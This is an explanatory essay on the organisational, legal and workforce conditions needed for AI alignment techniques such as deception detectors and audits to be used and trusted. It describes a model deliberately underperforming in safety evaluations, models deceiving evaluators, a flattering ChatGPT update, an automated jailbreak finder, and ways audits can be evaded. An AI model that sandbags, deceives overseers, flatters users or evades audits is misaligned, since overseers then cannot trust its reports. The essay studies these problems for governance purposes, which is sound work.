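# Institutional prerequisites for deploying advances in AI alignment

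## What an institutional prerequisite is

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people intend. Published plans for the field tend to list research goals, such as a method that detects when a model is deceiving its users. Such a method also needs things that research results don't supply: someone to run it, someone with the power to act on its findings, and a reason for people who had no part in building it to believe the results. An institutional prerequisite is an organisational, legal or workforce condition without which a working alignment technique would go unused, or would not deserve trust, in a given deployment.

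### Basic terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment guided by over 100 experts, defines alignment as a model's propensity to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. These may be the developer's, the users', a community's or society's. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) divides alignment into a normative problem (specifying how a system should act) and a technical one (getting the system to comply). An alignment technique is a method for addressing the technical problem, either by making a system act as intended or by finding out whether it does.

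Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) include only systems no more than a year behind the state of the art, so a model eventually stops being a frontier model as better ones appear. A developer is a company that trains frontier models. A deployer is an organisation that uses a model, whether or not it trained it. For example, a hospital that runs an assistant on another organisation's model is a deployer but not a developer.

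An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. An audit is wider, with an outside party using non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices against a standard. Usage varies, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also counts a company's review of itself as an audit.

Deployment means putting a system into operational use. Brundage and colleagues include use by the developer's own staff, who may be the first users. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain why internal use deserves separate attention. Companies often run "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and they can give a system permissions that no customer's copy would have, such as starting training runs or writing to experimental code. Outsiders also can't learn about these systems in the usual ways,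 through user complaints, journalists and competitors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced future systems will be used first inside the companies that build them.

So a safety check just before public release can come late. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said in a former alignment goal that a designated officer "can (and usually will)" allow a temporary internal deployment before the alignment audit is complete, provided that the company finishes the audit and seeks a second approval within a reasonable period (*Previous goals*, 2026). Anthropic retired the goal on October 19, 2026, while it reconsiders which alignment goals are most effective.

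### Milestones and prerequisites

A roadmap is a published plan that sets out research goals towards safe AI in order, with or without dates. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) is an example. As of May 2026, its dated goals covered policy as well as security, safeguards and alignment. A technical milestone is a research result on a roadmap.

Some milestones are stated in a single line, while others come with a test. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company's goal for interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings, was to reach the point by 2027 where it "can reliably detect most model problems". Anthropic also set a goal with a test, which was to build an automated method for finding jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to match the combined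 efforts of the hundreds of people in the company's bug bounty, which pays people who find jailbreaks. Anthropic reported success in October 2026. The system was tested on eight questions against three generations of the filters that guard against biological weapons requests. It beat the best human submission in 23 of the 24 pairings and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while bounty participants took weeks to months.

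The result is clear, but it does not establish who must repair a filter once the system has broken it, how soon they must do so, or whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. Anthropic also chose the test, ran it and judged the outcome. Questions like these are institutional, and the conditions that answer them fall under three headings.

- **Organisational conditions** concern who holds which powers and duties inside a developer, a deployer or an auditing body. An officer who may halt a launch is one example, and a fixed procedure for handling an alarm is another.
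- **Legal conditions** are enforceable rights, duties and protections. A regulator's power to demand a test result belongs here, as does a safe harbour, which is a legal promise that good-faith safety research or auditing will not bring punishment.
- **Workforce conditions** concern people: whether enough of them have the skills to run an evaluation, to audit one, or to investigate what it turns up.

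The headings overlap in practice. An independent audit needs one condition of each kind: skilled people, a right of access, and an employer whose income does not depend on what the audit finds.

### The removal test

An institution is a prerequisite for a deployment, rather than merely helpful, if, without it, nobody would use the technique or the people who need to rely on its result would have no reason to believe it. This test assumes that the technique works perfectly and that everything else stays the same.

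Assuming a perfect safety method rules out the usual explanation for why a method makes no difference, which is that the method was poor. If even a perfect method would have made no difference, better research cannot fix the problem.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a deception detector as a method that could predict when an AI system is being strategically deceptive, without necessarily needing evidence from the system's behaviour. The paper defines strategic deception as systematic attempts to cause a false belief in someone in order to bring about some outcome, which excludes cases where a model is merely wrong. A developer could use such a detector in safety evaluations, during deployment, or in training.

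A developer is a week from releasing a model when a detector correctly shows that the model underperformed on purpose in its safety evaluations. The safety team circulates a report of the finding, but no officer, committee or regulator has the authority to hold a release on such grounds, so the developer releases the model on schedule.

Companies where nobody can stop a launch are rare, because the chief executive nearly always can. In a more realistic case, someone has the power but nobody has a duty to use it when a particular kind of finding arrives, so decision-makers weigh the finding against the release date and the sales forecast. Something close to this happened in 2025, when OpenAI launched an update to ChatGPT that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI wrote afterwards that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, while the evaluations and user trials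 looked positive. It later withdrew the update and called the launch "the wrong call".

The OpenAI case only partly matches the thought experiment. OpenAI did have people who could decide, but they had only an impression to go on, whereas the thought experiment supplies a proof. A good test for flattery might well have changed their minds, which counts in favour of more technical work. But part of the gap was organisational. OpenAI also reported that its ongoing research on related issues, such as emotional reliance on the model, had not yet become part of its deployment process.

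**Only the company sees the result.** In this case, someone has the authority to stop a launch, but the developer keeps everything about the detector to itself. It runs the detector, finds no deception and announces this. A hospital, insurer or government reading the announcement can't tell whether the developer ran the detector on an earlier version of the model or left out an awkward finding, because the wording would be the same. The detector's accuracy doesn't help these readers, because they doubt the developer's report of the result.

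In this case the developer can still use the detector and hold back a bad model because of what it finds, but outsiders have no good reason to believe the reported results. Brundage and colleagues think third parties are right to be sceptical of companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. This also hurts the honest developer, because a careless competitor can publish the same claim at less expense. A long record of candour might earn a company some trust without an audit, though probably not enough for a purchase where a hidden fault could kill people.

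Existing deception detectors are some way from perfect, and it is hard to measure how far. Smith and colleagues argue that a proper test needs examples that researchers can confidently label as honest or deceptive, and that such examples are lacking. For instance, it is unclear whether a model told to play a deceitful character is deceiving anyone.

Researchers are nevertheless building less ambitious detectors. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) recorded AI agents doing everyday office and shopping tasks and had an AI judge compare the agents' reports with their actions. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity as input, to identify the misleading reports. They call this experiment preliminary and note that the performance of detectors in earlier work varied with the setting and the type of lie.

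Suppose, for illustration, that a probe catches 60% of deceptive runs and wrongly flags 2% of honest ones, and that 100 of 10,000 runs are deceptive. The probe would catch 60 of these and miss 40. It would also raise 198 false alarms among the 9,900 honest runs, so fewer than one alarm in four would be genuine. Somebody has to choose the threshold, investigate some 260 alarms and decide what to do about the remaining doubt. An imperfect technique therefore depends more on the institutions around it than a perfect one would, and the removal test, if anything, understates this dependence.

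The test can also miss a prerequisite when two bodies perform the same function. If a company's board and a regulator can each stop a launch, removing either one leaves the other in place, so neither looks necessary, even though at least one of them is. The test therefore works better when applied to a function (somebody with the authority to stop a launch) than to a particular body that performs it.

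### How strong the dependence is

Some prerequisites matter more than others. *Beyond Model Readiness* (Legara, Jose and Martinez, 2026) presents a framework for AI in public services, called Institutional Alignment Readiness, that sorts an institution's deficits by how they should affect deployment. Blocking deficits mean that deployment must not proceed, scoping deficits justify no more than a pilot, and a third kind allows deployment as long as someone monitors the problem. In the paper's examples, unresolved legality of data sharing may be a hard stop, while limited operator training may still permit a pilot under tighter safeguards.

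The same grading works for alignment techniques if the mildest category becomes conditions that only save money or time.

| Strength | Without the condition | Example with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks deployment | The technique gives no justification for deploying | Nobody has authority to act on an alarm |
| Limits scope | The technique justifies a smaller or more closely supervised deployment | Reviewers can investigate only 25 alarms a day |
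| Makes it cheaper or faster | The technique still works and people still believe it, at greater cost | Auditors have no common report format |

"Blocks" means that the technique can't justify the deployment. A company may still launch, as in the case where nobody can stop it. The invented numbers above give a rough scope limit. At about 260 alarms per 10,000 runs, a team that can investigate 25 alarms a day can properly oversee about 1,000 runs a day, and a larger deployment would leave some alarms uninvestigated.

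A condition's grade depends on the deployment. Outside verification may be a convenience for a tool that summarises a developer's own meeting notes, but blocking for a system that a defence ministry is about to buy. Legara and colleagues decline to set universal cut-offs because their two cases, both from one school system, could not support them. Sharper cut-offs are unlikely for frontier models, where there is less experience to draw on.

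### What the term leaves out

Much AI policy fails the removal test, which is no criticism of the policy. Amodei favours export controls on advanced chips, partly because a lead of one or two years over China could give interpretability time to mature. The controls would help a technique get developed, but once it existed, a company could run it and an auditor could check it without them. The distinction is not clear-cut, because Amodei also expects that without such a lead, geopolitical pressure would make any slowdown impossible. If so, a company might feel unable to act on an alarm. But the missing prerequisite would then be the ability to hold a launch under competitive pressure, and export controls are one disputed way of providing it.

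Law can be part of an alignment technique or an institutional prerequisite for one. Kolt and colleagues distinguish building legal rules into AI systems from regulating the firms that make them. Training a model to respect the law of fraud is an alignment technique, whereas a statute that entitles an inspector to see the test results can be a prerequisite for trusting that technique. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the broader argument that aligned models would not be enough, because even agents trained for alignment can produce harmful collective outcomes. That may be right, but the removal test concerns only whether a technique can do its own job.

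An institutional prerequisite is always specific to a technique and a deployment, which distinguishes it from general "AI readiness". Maturity models rate a whole organisation's capacity to adopt AI, but Legara and colleagues point out that a ministry or hospital may score well and still lack the staff, data arrangements or legal groundwork that a particular system requires.

Technical tools used in governance are easy to confuse with institutions. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) defines technical AI governance as analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. In 2026, Anthropic built a prototype that checks that a model's outputs come from a specific set of weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An auditor could use a tool developed from it to confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed the tests. Without an auditor who has a right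 to see the records, the tool would reassure only its owner. Some institutions also have to wait for tools. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for grading audits, but judge the top two not yet feasible, technically or organisationally.

Six conditions are the main candidates for the removal test:

- auditors in sufficient number, with the skills the work needs;
- access for outside evaluators to a developer's systems, staff and documents;
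- independence of those evaluators from the developer's interests;
- reporting of incidents and near misses, so that failures in use become known;
- legal authority to require tests, to protect the people who carry them out, and to stop a deployment;
- people inside developers and deployers who are able to act on a finding.

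## The argument that alignment techniques depend on institutions

The removal test can show that a deployment needs an institution, but not that anyone should start building it now. A government could wait until a technique works and then set up whatever the technique turns out to need. The argument against waiting has four steps:

1. A technique lowers risk only where someone applies it.
2. The people who must apply it often have reasons not to, or cannot show others that they did.
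3. The institutions that would fix this can take longer to build than the technique.
4. So work on those institutions must start before the technique is ready.

### How far a technique reaches

How much an alignment technique reduces risk depends on how widely it is used as well as how well it works. As a rough illustration, suppose a technique removes 90% of the risk from the systems it covers, those systems account for 60% of AI use, and all use carries equal risk. Total risk falls by 54%. Perfecting the technique would raise the reduction to 60%, whereas extending the imperfect version to 80% of use would raise it to 72%. Coverage matters even more if careless developers account for a disproportionate share of the risk, which seems likely.

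In the case of image generators, OpenAI's safeguards worked on its own product but did very little about the wider problem of non-consensual sexual deepfakes. Stephen Casper, who researches AI safeguards and governance and studies these deepfakes, described the history to the podcaster Liron Shapira in June 2026. When OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, it filtered the training data, screened users' prompts, kept the model on its own servers and banned accounts. Casper has found no sign that any online community ever made such deepfakes consistently with DALL-E 2. Stable Diffusion, a comparable model that anyone could download, came out four months later. Its training data came from the internet and included a lot of pornography. Deepfake communities grew up around open models instead.

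These safeguards were designed against misuse, which is a different danger from a model that deceives people without being instructed to, but the point about coverage applies to both. A better technique could also extend coverage. Casper's technical work, for example, aims at safeguards that still work after someone retrains an open model on harmful data, though the developer would still have to build them in before release.

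Casper made the general case in a March 2025 essay, *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*. He argued that alignment is sufficient for safety only if systemic effects cause no catastrophe and the people in control of AI are reliably benevolent and responsible. He compared AI to nuclear technology, whose "alignment" problem engineers have virtually solved, in that reactors produce energy and warheads destroy cities when their users want them to. The danger of nuclear war still remains for institutional reasons.

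The analogy has limits. A warhead has no aims of its own, and one commenter complained that Casper had left out the danger that alignment research began with, an AI whose goals are incompatible with human survival. Reactor safety is also an odd example of a purely technical success, because it relies on licensing, inspection and trained operators. The same commenter would have felt much more confident if the culture of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme dominated AI development. These points weaken the analogy as a guide to what AI will do, but they don't show that good engineering is enough. Safety engineers reached a similar view long ago. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes a field that has studied accidents in partly automated systems for decades. Its core assumption is that design choices about a model or algorithm cannot make an AI system safe by themselves,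 so the hazard analysis has to include the institutions around it.

Steven Byrnes, who works on technical alignment, replied that hardly anyone in the field thinks a technical solution would be enough, and that Casper was treating two complementary kinds of work as rivals. He gave the example of BSL-4, the strictest grade of laboratory containment. Inventing BSL-4 was not a waste of time, he wrote, even though the Wuhan Institute of Virology was still studying potential pandemic viruses under the much weaker BSL-2. He argued that some people should make strict containment cheap and easy to use, while others press laboratories to use it and still others argue against studying such viruses at all. Casper agreed that it is good to have BSL-4, but said he was addressing frontier companies and their allies, whose focus on alignment he considers out of proportion to its usefulness.

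The two disagree more deeply about whether alignment needs to get better. Casper thinks it more likely than not that existing methods are already good enough, while Byrnes expects future systems to be much harder to align. By June 2026 Casper had gone further, telling Shapira that he would halt research on aligning superintelligent (smarter-than-human) systems with their creators' goals. One reason was the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who observed that more efficient steam engines could increase total coal use by making steam power cheaper. Similarly, a technique that halves the risk of each deployment raises total risk if deployments more than double. That is possible, but Casper offered no measurement of either quantity. The case for preparing institutions doesn't depend on this stronger claim and partly conflicts with it, since there is less reason to prepare for a better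 technique if none is necessary.

### Reasons to skip it, and trouble proving otherwise

Several failures of 2025 suggest that developers leave known remedies unused. Casper's examples are a ChatGPT update that flattered users, praise of Hitler by xAI's chatbot Grok, and a Grok feature that let users undress people in photographs. He says that researchers understood the first two problems well enough by the end of 2023 to prevent them, and that preventing the third required no research, only a limit on what users could do. But failures tend to look more foreseeable afterwards, and Casper also says that other companies did reasonably well at avoiding ChatGPT's failure. OpenAI's care with DALL-E 2 shows that a developer sometimes applies burdensome safeguards. The evidence therefore supports no claim stronger than that developers often leave known remedies unused.

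Competition is the obvious reason a company might skip a safeguard. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom, though he also hopes companies will compete on safety. Restraint by one company may achieve little. Downes (2026), in a commentary on Amodei's piece, relays Anthropic's statement that a pause by a single lab would change who leads without creating the missing wider deliberation.

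A developer also bears only a small part of the harm from the worst outcomes. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, David Krueger imagines earning a billion dollars from a system that has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With roughly eight billion people alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths, nearly all of them among people who get none of the money. Krueger adds that partial progress on alignment can increase the temptation to deploy. Nobody has much incentive to deploy a badly aligned system, but a somewhat better one does useful work before anyone has good grounds to trust it. He calls this the "ditch of danger".

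Developers' motives for adopting a technique therefore depend on what it does. A method that makes a model better at following instructions also makes it easier to sell, so developers will adopt it without outside pressure. The worry applies mainly to methods that cost money, slow people down or produce reasons to delay a launch, and a deception detector may do all three.

Even developers who want to be careful may not apply an alignment technique if they cannot verify that others are applying it too. Suppose two developers each decide whether to apply a costly technique, and neither can see what the other does. The numbers below are invented and show one developer's payoffs. The other developer's are the same.

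| | Rival applies it | Rival skips it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer applies it | 3 | 0 |
| Developer skips it | 2 | 1 |

Both developers do best if both apply the technique, so neither gains by skipping it if the other applies it. But a developer that thinks its rival will apply it with probability *p* expects 3*p* from applying it and 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, from skipping it. Applying it is the better choice only if *p* is above one half. Two developers that both prefer the safe outcome can therefore skip the technique because each doubts the other will apply it. A trusted auditor could prevent this just by letting each see what the other has done.

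Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that monitoring alone is too weak. Amodei had compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to banking supervision, and Karpf objects that bank regulators are effective only because serious government penalties back them. This objection is too strong for the payoffs in the table, where information is enough. It holds if skipping while the rival complies yields 4 instead of 2, because each developer then does better by skipping, regardless of what the other does. A fine of more than 1 would restore the safe outcome if someone could detect the skipping. Real frontier competition probably includes some situations where information is enough and some where penalties are needed.

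### Whether institutions are really slower

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello to another tree. Four years earlier, he said, AI models could barely write a sensible line of code, and now they wrote most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. He welcomed policymakers' growing openness to action but worried that their early steps were at least a year behind the technology.

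This compares law with AI capabilities, but the argument for starting early depends on comparing institutions with alignment techniques, which may progress at a different speed from capabilities. Some techniques arrive quickly, such as Anthropic's automated jailbreak finder, which met its target about three months before the deadline. The hardest techniques may take longer. Lifland (2026), writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, says the field is more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI speeding up the research. If so, some institutions could be ready long before the technique they are meant to support, though this would help little if developers built superintelligence without that technique.

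A second complication is that slow organisations also slow the adoption of AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit society's transformation more than progress in capabilities does. They see existing institutions as a source of stability but in need of serious reform. Their view supports the claim that institutions change slowly, but a hospital that takes five years to adopt a system can use that time to learn how to check it. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) had argued that AI takes decades to spread through high-stakes uses. Casper also expects a gap of years between AI being able to automate a great deal and actually doing so.

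Some sectors adopt AI more quickly. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, conclude that AI adoption in US critical infrastructure is outpacing the ability to safeguard against the risks. AI developers also face few of the obstacles that hospitals do, since they can use a new model on their own code before releasing it to customers. Institutions are most likely to come too late inside developers and in sectors that adopt AI quickly.

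### An excellent auditor with no valid test

Institutions also depend on techniques. An audit firm might have skilled staff, complete access, no stake in the outcome and the legal power to block a release, but it still needs a test that distinguishes deceptive models from honest ones to certify that models are not deceiving their evaluators. If the only available test flags 10% of deceptive models and 10% of honest ones, the audit adds no information. If one model in five is deceptive before the audit, one in five of the models that pass will be deceptive too. A test that caught 80% of deceptive models, with the same rate of false alarms, would reduce that share to one in nineteen.

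The bad test is more dangerous because the firm is trustworthy. Buyers have strong reasons to believe the firm's certificate, so they may give a certified model more freedom than they would give an unaudited one.

Established safety testing has gone wrong in this way. An Edinburgh Futures Institute blog post points out that engineers designed seatbelts and crash-test dummies around the average male body, and that cars went on to kill women at much higher rates. It also describes how pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, routinely failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the Covid pandemic. *AI as Normal Technology* describes an AI tool for predicting sepsis, made by the health-software company Epic, that passed internal validation and then failed in hospitals. Deception detectors could fail in the same way, because their accuracy is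 so hard to measure.

Institutions can refuse to approve a system even before the technical problem is solved. If the law puts the burden of proof on the developer, an auditor with no valid test can withhold its certificate. The extreme case is never building superintelligence, which Byrnes gives as one of two ways humanity could avoid extinction. This would require very strong institutions but no alignment technique. The other way is to find adequate safety practices and make sure that the relevant people follow them. Byrnes thinks the first way would be very hard, as would both parts of the second.

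Refusal, however, stops honest and deceptive models alike, and a regulator whose only ground is ignorance will face growing pressure to give way as the forgone benefits mount. Institutions can also help expose a bad test, as use in hospitals exposed the problem with the sepsis tool. The objection defeats any plan to build institutions first and do the science later, but it does not weaken the case for doing both at once.

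### Smarter AI and committed insiders

One commenter on Casper's essay doubted that present institutional problems would matter for more than a few decades. The commenter argued that if people manage to control or align powerful AI, global coordination would change completely, because being smarter solves most coordination problems. Casper replied that their disagreement depended on whether ordinary institutions would lose control to a small regime, which he thought unlikely. The commenter denied assuming such a loss of control, and noted that the internet and widespread democracy had already forced governments to change how they operate.

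AI could plausibly make institutions faster. Amodei says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to get through the regulatory pipeline, and thinks AI simulation or analysis may soon replace some of the slow experiments. But some coordination problems come from conflicting interests, which would remain even if every party had a cleverer adviser. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), reject the hope that artificial general intelligence will bring a truly post-human bureaucracy. Timing is a bigger problem for the objection. It begins with "if people manage to control or align powerful AI", but the institutions in question are meant to help with that stage, before anyone has good reason to trust a superintelligence's help.

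Another hope rests on a few determined employees. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a company in a hurry, where only ten employees take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. They have perhaps 3% of its computing power and little political capital, so the measures they introduce must need few resources and not get in colleagues' way. Shlegeris, who works on such measures at Redwood Research, thinks the ten could still reduce the risk substantially, especially if outsiders do research that they can adopt.

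Commenters thought this was optimistic. One, drawing on experience at Google, said that almost every useful safety measure affects someone's workflow, except for monitoring a company's internal AI use after the fact, which would disrupt little. The same commenter put the likely share of computing power closer to 0.3%. Others expected the company to keep the ten from seeing what other teams were doing, or to stop hiring people like them.

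Ten such people may well be better than none, and their situation shows that a technique that takes few resources and causes little disruption needs less institutional support than a demanding one. But they are themselves an institutional prerequisite, because they are the people able to act on a finding. They also have no power to hold back a release if the company ignores them, and a government or customer has no more reason to believe their private results than the company's public ones.

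### When the work has to start

An institution's lead time is the time from when people start building it to when it can do its job. If a technique is three years away and the institution has a lead time of five years, starting today leaves a two-year gap in which the technique exists but nobody can rely on it. Waiting until the technique arrives makes the gap five years. If the technique is ten years away, the builders can wait five years without causing a gap.

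The example shows that the original argument assumes more than necessary. Work on any institution that takes time to build should begin before the technique is ready, even if the technique takes longer to develop. The institution has to be the slower of the two only to support the claim that work must start immediately. Since nobody knows when a given technique will arrive, the choice is between risking an idle institution and risking a technique that nobody can rely on.

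Starting early can also produce the wrong institution. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could foresee risks from biological weapons and dangerous autonomous behaviour, but not their exact form or the best way to test for them. He feared that legislation written then would impose pointless requirements and miss the most important dangers. Anthropic had met the same problem in its voluntary safety rules. He writes that with a fixed list of requirements, those that matter very little could easily take up 95% of the compliance effort. He supported transparency laws in the meantime, and by June 2026 he thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

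This is a good reason to delay the parts of an institution that depend on what the eventual technique measures, such as pass marks, test procedures and certificates. Much of the rest, including training for auditors, a right of access for outsiders and the authority to stop a release, is needed whether the test examines a model's behaviour or its internal activity.

Slowing AI development could provide more time instead, and Amodei recommends it in his September essay so that risk prevention can keep up. But Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably require international coordination. Negotiating an international agreement would also take time.

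The argument still holds for techniques that burden their users, or whose results outsiders could not verify without an institution's help. For these techniques, work on the parts of an institution that don't depend on technical details should start early enough to finish before the first deployment that needs them, while research continues on the technique and on whether its test is valid. That deployment may be inside the developer, months before there is a product to certify.

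## Audit capacity and the people it requires

Audit capacity is the amount of competent auditing available in a given period. An audit needs skilled people, methods that work, an agreed standard and an accredited firm (one that a recognised body has judged competent), so whichever of these is scarcest sets the limit. Suppose there are enough software testers for twelve audits a year, enough accredited firms to lead eight, and enough biological weapons specialists for five. Only five full audits a year are then possible, and training more testers won't produce a sixth. Methods and standards are harder to count than people, but they can limit capacity just as much. Without a valid test for deception, for example, auditors can't certify any model as honest.

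### Evaluations, audits and certificates

Auditors usually get part of their evidence from evaluations, but an audit covers more than test results. A certificate may follow the audit, as a short public statement that the company or system met the standard.

If a developer announces that its deception detector found nothing, an evaluator can run the detector again. An auditor should also find out whether the announcement left anything out and what the company would have done if the detector had raised an alarm. A buyer who sees only the audit certificate learns none of this unless the certificate states what the auditor examined.

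Definitions of "audit" differ. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* counts evaluations of AI systems as one of five categories of audit. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) reserves "audit" for checks on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and uses "assurance" for a broader and more constructive review that also covers how an organisation built the system. The choice of definition affects any count of auditors, because many organisations called auditors only test models. Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors at the end of 2025 concentrated on what models can do and paid comparatively little attention to a company's risk governance or safety culture.

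Certificates also go out of date. A company can change a filter, a system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) or the tools a model may use without changing the model, and an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want each certificate to list the conditions it rests on and to lapse or drop a grade when any of those conditions changes. This would make certificates more accurate, but auditors would have more work than one audit per company per year.

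### The four AI Assurance Levels

An auditor can be right about everything they examined but still draw the wrong conclusion about the company, which Brundage and colleagues call an abstraction error. For example, an auditor may clear a developer's main chatbot without examining a riskier internal model, or find the public product well defended when the model's weights are easy to steal. Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs) grade audits by how many such errors, and how much dishonesty, the auditor can rule out. The cost estimates also come from Brundage and colleagues, who describe them as very uncertain.

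| Level | Typical work | What auditors take on trust | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months on one system, with some internal documents | Most of what the company tells them | Undisclosed systems, gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months, with partial access to model internals, staff interviews and reruns of company tests | That the areas they sample are typical and the company is not actively deceiving them | Problems outside the sample, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
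| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access to all models and authority to examine anything | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Sabotaged monitoring, collusion between several parties, tampered hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with hardware checks, unannounced inspections and several independent teams | That well-studied cryptography is sound | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

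The deception detector illustrates the grades. At AAL-1, an auditor could test the model and read the company's account of its detector results, but would have to trust that the account was complete. At AAL-2, the auditor would rerun a sample of the company's tests, confirm that the tested model matches the one on sale, and check that managers followed their own release procedure. An AAL-3 auditor should also know about any other major model the company has that was never tested with the detector. AAL-4 is for readers who suspect the company of falsifying its records, and Brundage and colleagues envision it for uses such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

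They call AAL-1 the peak of current practice because most evaluators get only an ordinary user's access, under one-off contracts, to assess a single snapshot of a model. One of the few assessments they place at this level is a review by METR, a non-profit evaluator, of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. They also concede that work at AAL-1 would not count as an audit by the standards of some other fields. Including it seems reasonable as a starting point, but a buyer who assumes "audited" means what it does for company accounts will expect too much.

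In January 2026 they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year, provided people invested in standard methods and ways to protect company secrets. The methods, at least, seem to be behind schedule. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* in September 2026 that there was still no standard for what a rigorous audit involves. A narrower standard, AEF-1, covers some of the terms on which evaluators work, including disclosure of conflicts of interest.

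At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors have to establish that the company has left out nothing important, which is harder than analysing what it shows them, as they do at the lower levels. A very small act can matter a great deal, such as switching off a safety feature or carrying a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. One proposed remedy is compute accounting, which tracks a company's computing power closely enough that a large secret training run would leave a visible gap. Another is to pay whistleblowers who report unaccounted-for computing power or stolen models.

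The decisive evidence in an audit is often what the company has the best reasons to keep secret. Cryptography may help, because a developer could prove a fact about its model without revealing the model. So far the tools work only at small scale. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute tested software for evaluations that protect both parties' secrets, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Because a company can undo a safeguard in moments, the checking has to be continuous.

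Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if significant investment began soon, though they marked both dates as uncertain. Both dates look optimistic, partly because AAL-3 requires several accredited auditors on engagements lasting years, and accreditation for this work has barely begun.

### How many people an audit needs

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role. He argues that a team cannot audit a developer's job if none of its members understand it. Someone who has never run a large training run may not know which log to ask for, or may not notice that an explanation makes no sense.

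Requiring auditors to mirror the roles at the company they audit is too strict as a rule for every audit. An auditor who only wants to confirm that a company ran its published tests needs people who understand those tests, but not a chip specialist. Auditors who do mirror the company's roles don't need to match its headcount, since one data engineer can check a sample of the work of fifty. The requirement fits best at AAL-3, where everything the company does is in scope. Even there, several firms can supply the expertise. Brundage and colleagues suggest a lead auditor who takes responsibility for the whole audit and brings in subcontractors for specialities such as biological weapons, perhaps with a large professional services firm working alongside a small AI evaluator.

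If a serious annual audit takes eight people four months, auditing six developers would require 16 full-time auditors. If the law also required three separate risk evaluations a year at each developer, and each took eight people two months, that would add 24 auditors, for a total of 40. This is a rough estimate based on invented team sizes, and the total would grow quickly if each model needed its own evaluation or if auditors stayed all year. Twenty permanent auditors at each developer would bring the total to 120.

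An auditing profession of 40 people, or even 120, would be tiny, but few people could do the hardest parts of the job. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that too few people have the skills to staff a strong auditing regime. Kevin Frazier, a law professor whose courses teach some of those skills, told her that "the AI universe is a very small one". Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that designs audit standards, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask", though not an insurmountable one.

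The existing organisations are small compared with the companies they examine. An arrangement announced in October 2026 gives employee-like access to six METR staff. The UK's AI Security Institute, one of the largest public bodies in the field, said in 2025 that it had more than 100 technical staff. That is more than an estimate of 40, but those people have research and government work to do, and most of them test models, which takes different skills from reviewing how a company makes decisions.

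### Pay and training

Audit firms need the same people developers want to hire, and it is hard for them to compete. Under the cost estimates for AAL-2, a fee of $1 million spread over 32 person-months comes to about $31,000 a month, or $375,000 a year, for each auditor. The firm must pay for computing, insurance, management and idle time out of that before paying salaries. Leading developers can offer senior researchers more, as well as shares in the company. Higher fees would help, but depending on large fees from the companies it audits would threaten a firm's independence.

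Owning shares in AI developers creates another conflict of interest for auditors. Many experts on frontier AI hold such equity, often because they used to work at the developers, and former employees of a private company may be unable to sell quickly. Brundage and colleagues think that excluding everyone with equity could leave too few qualified auditors. They would bar anyone with direct equity in the audited company from leading the audit, and let others take part if they disclose their holdings. Recent employees could do narrow technical tasks as subcontractors if a long waiting period would shrink the pool too much. These compromises are sensible, but they give up some independence to gain capacity.

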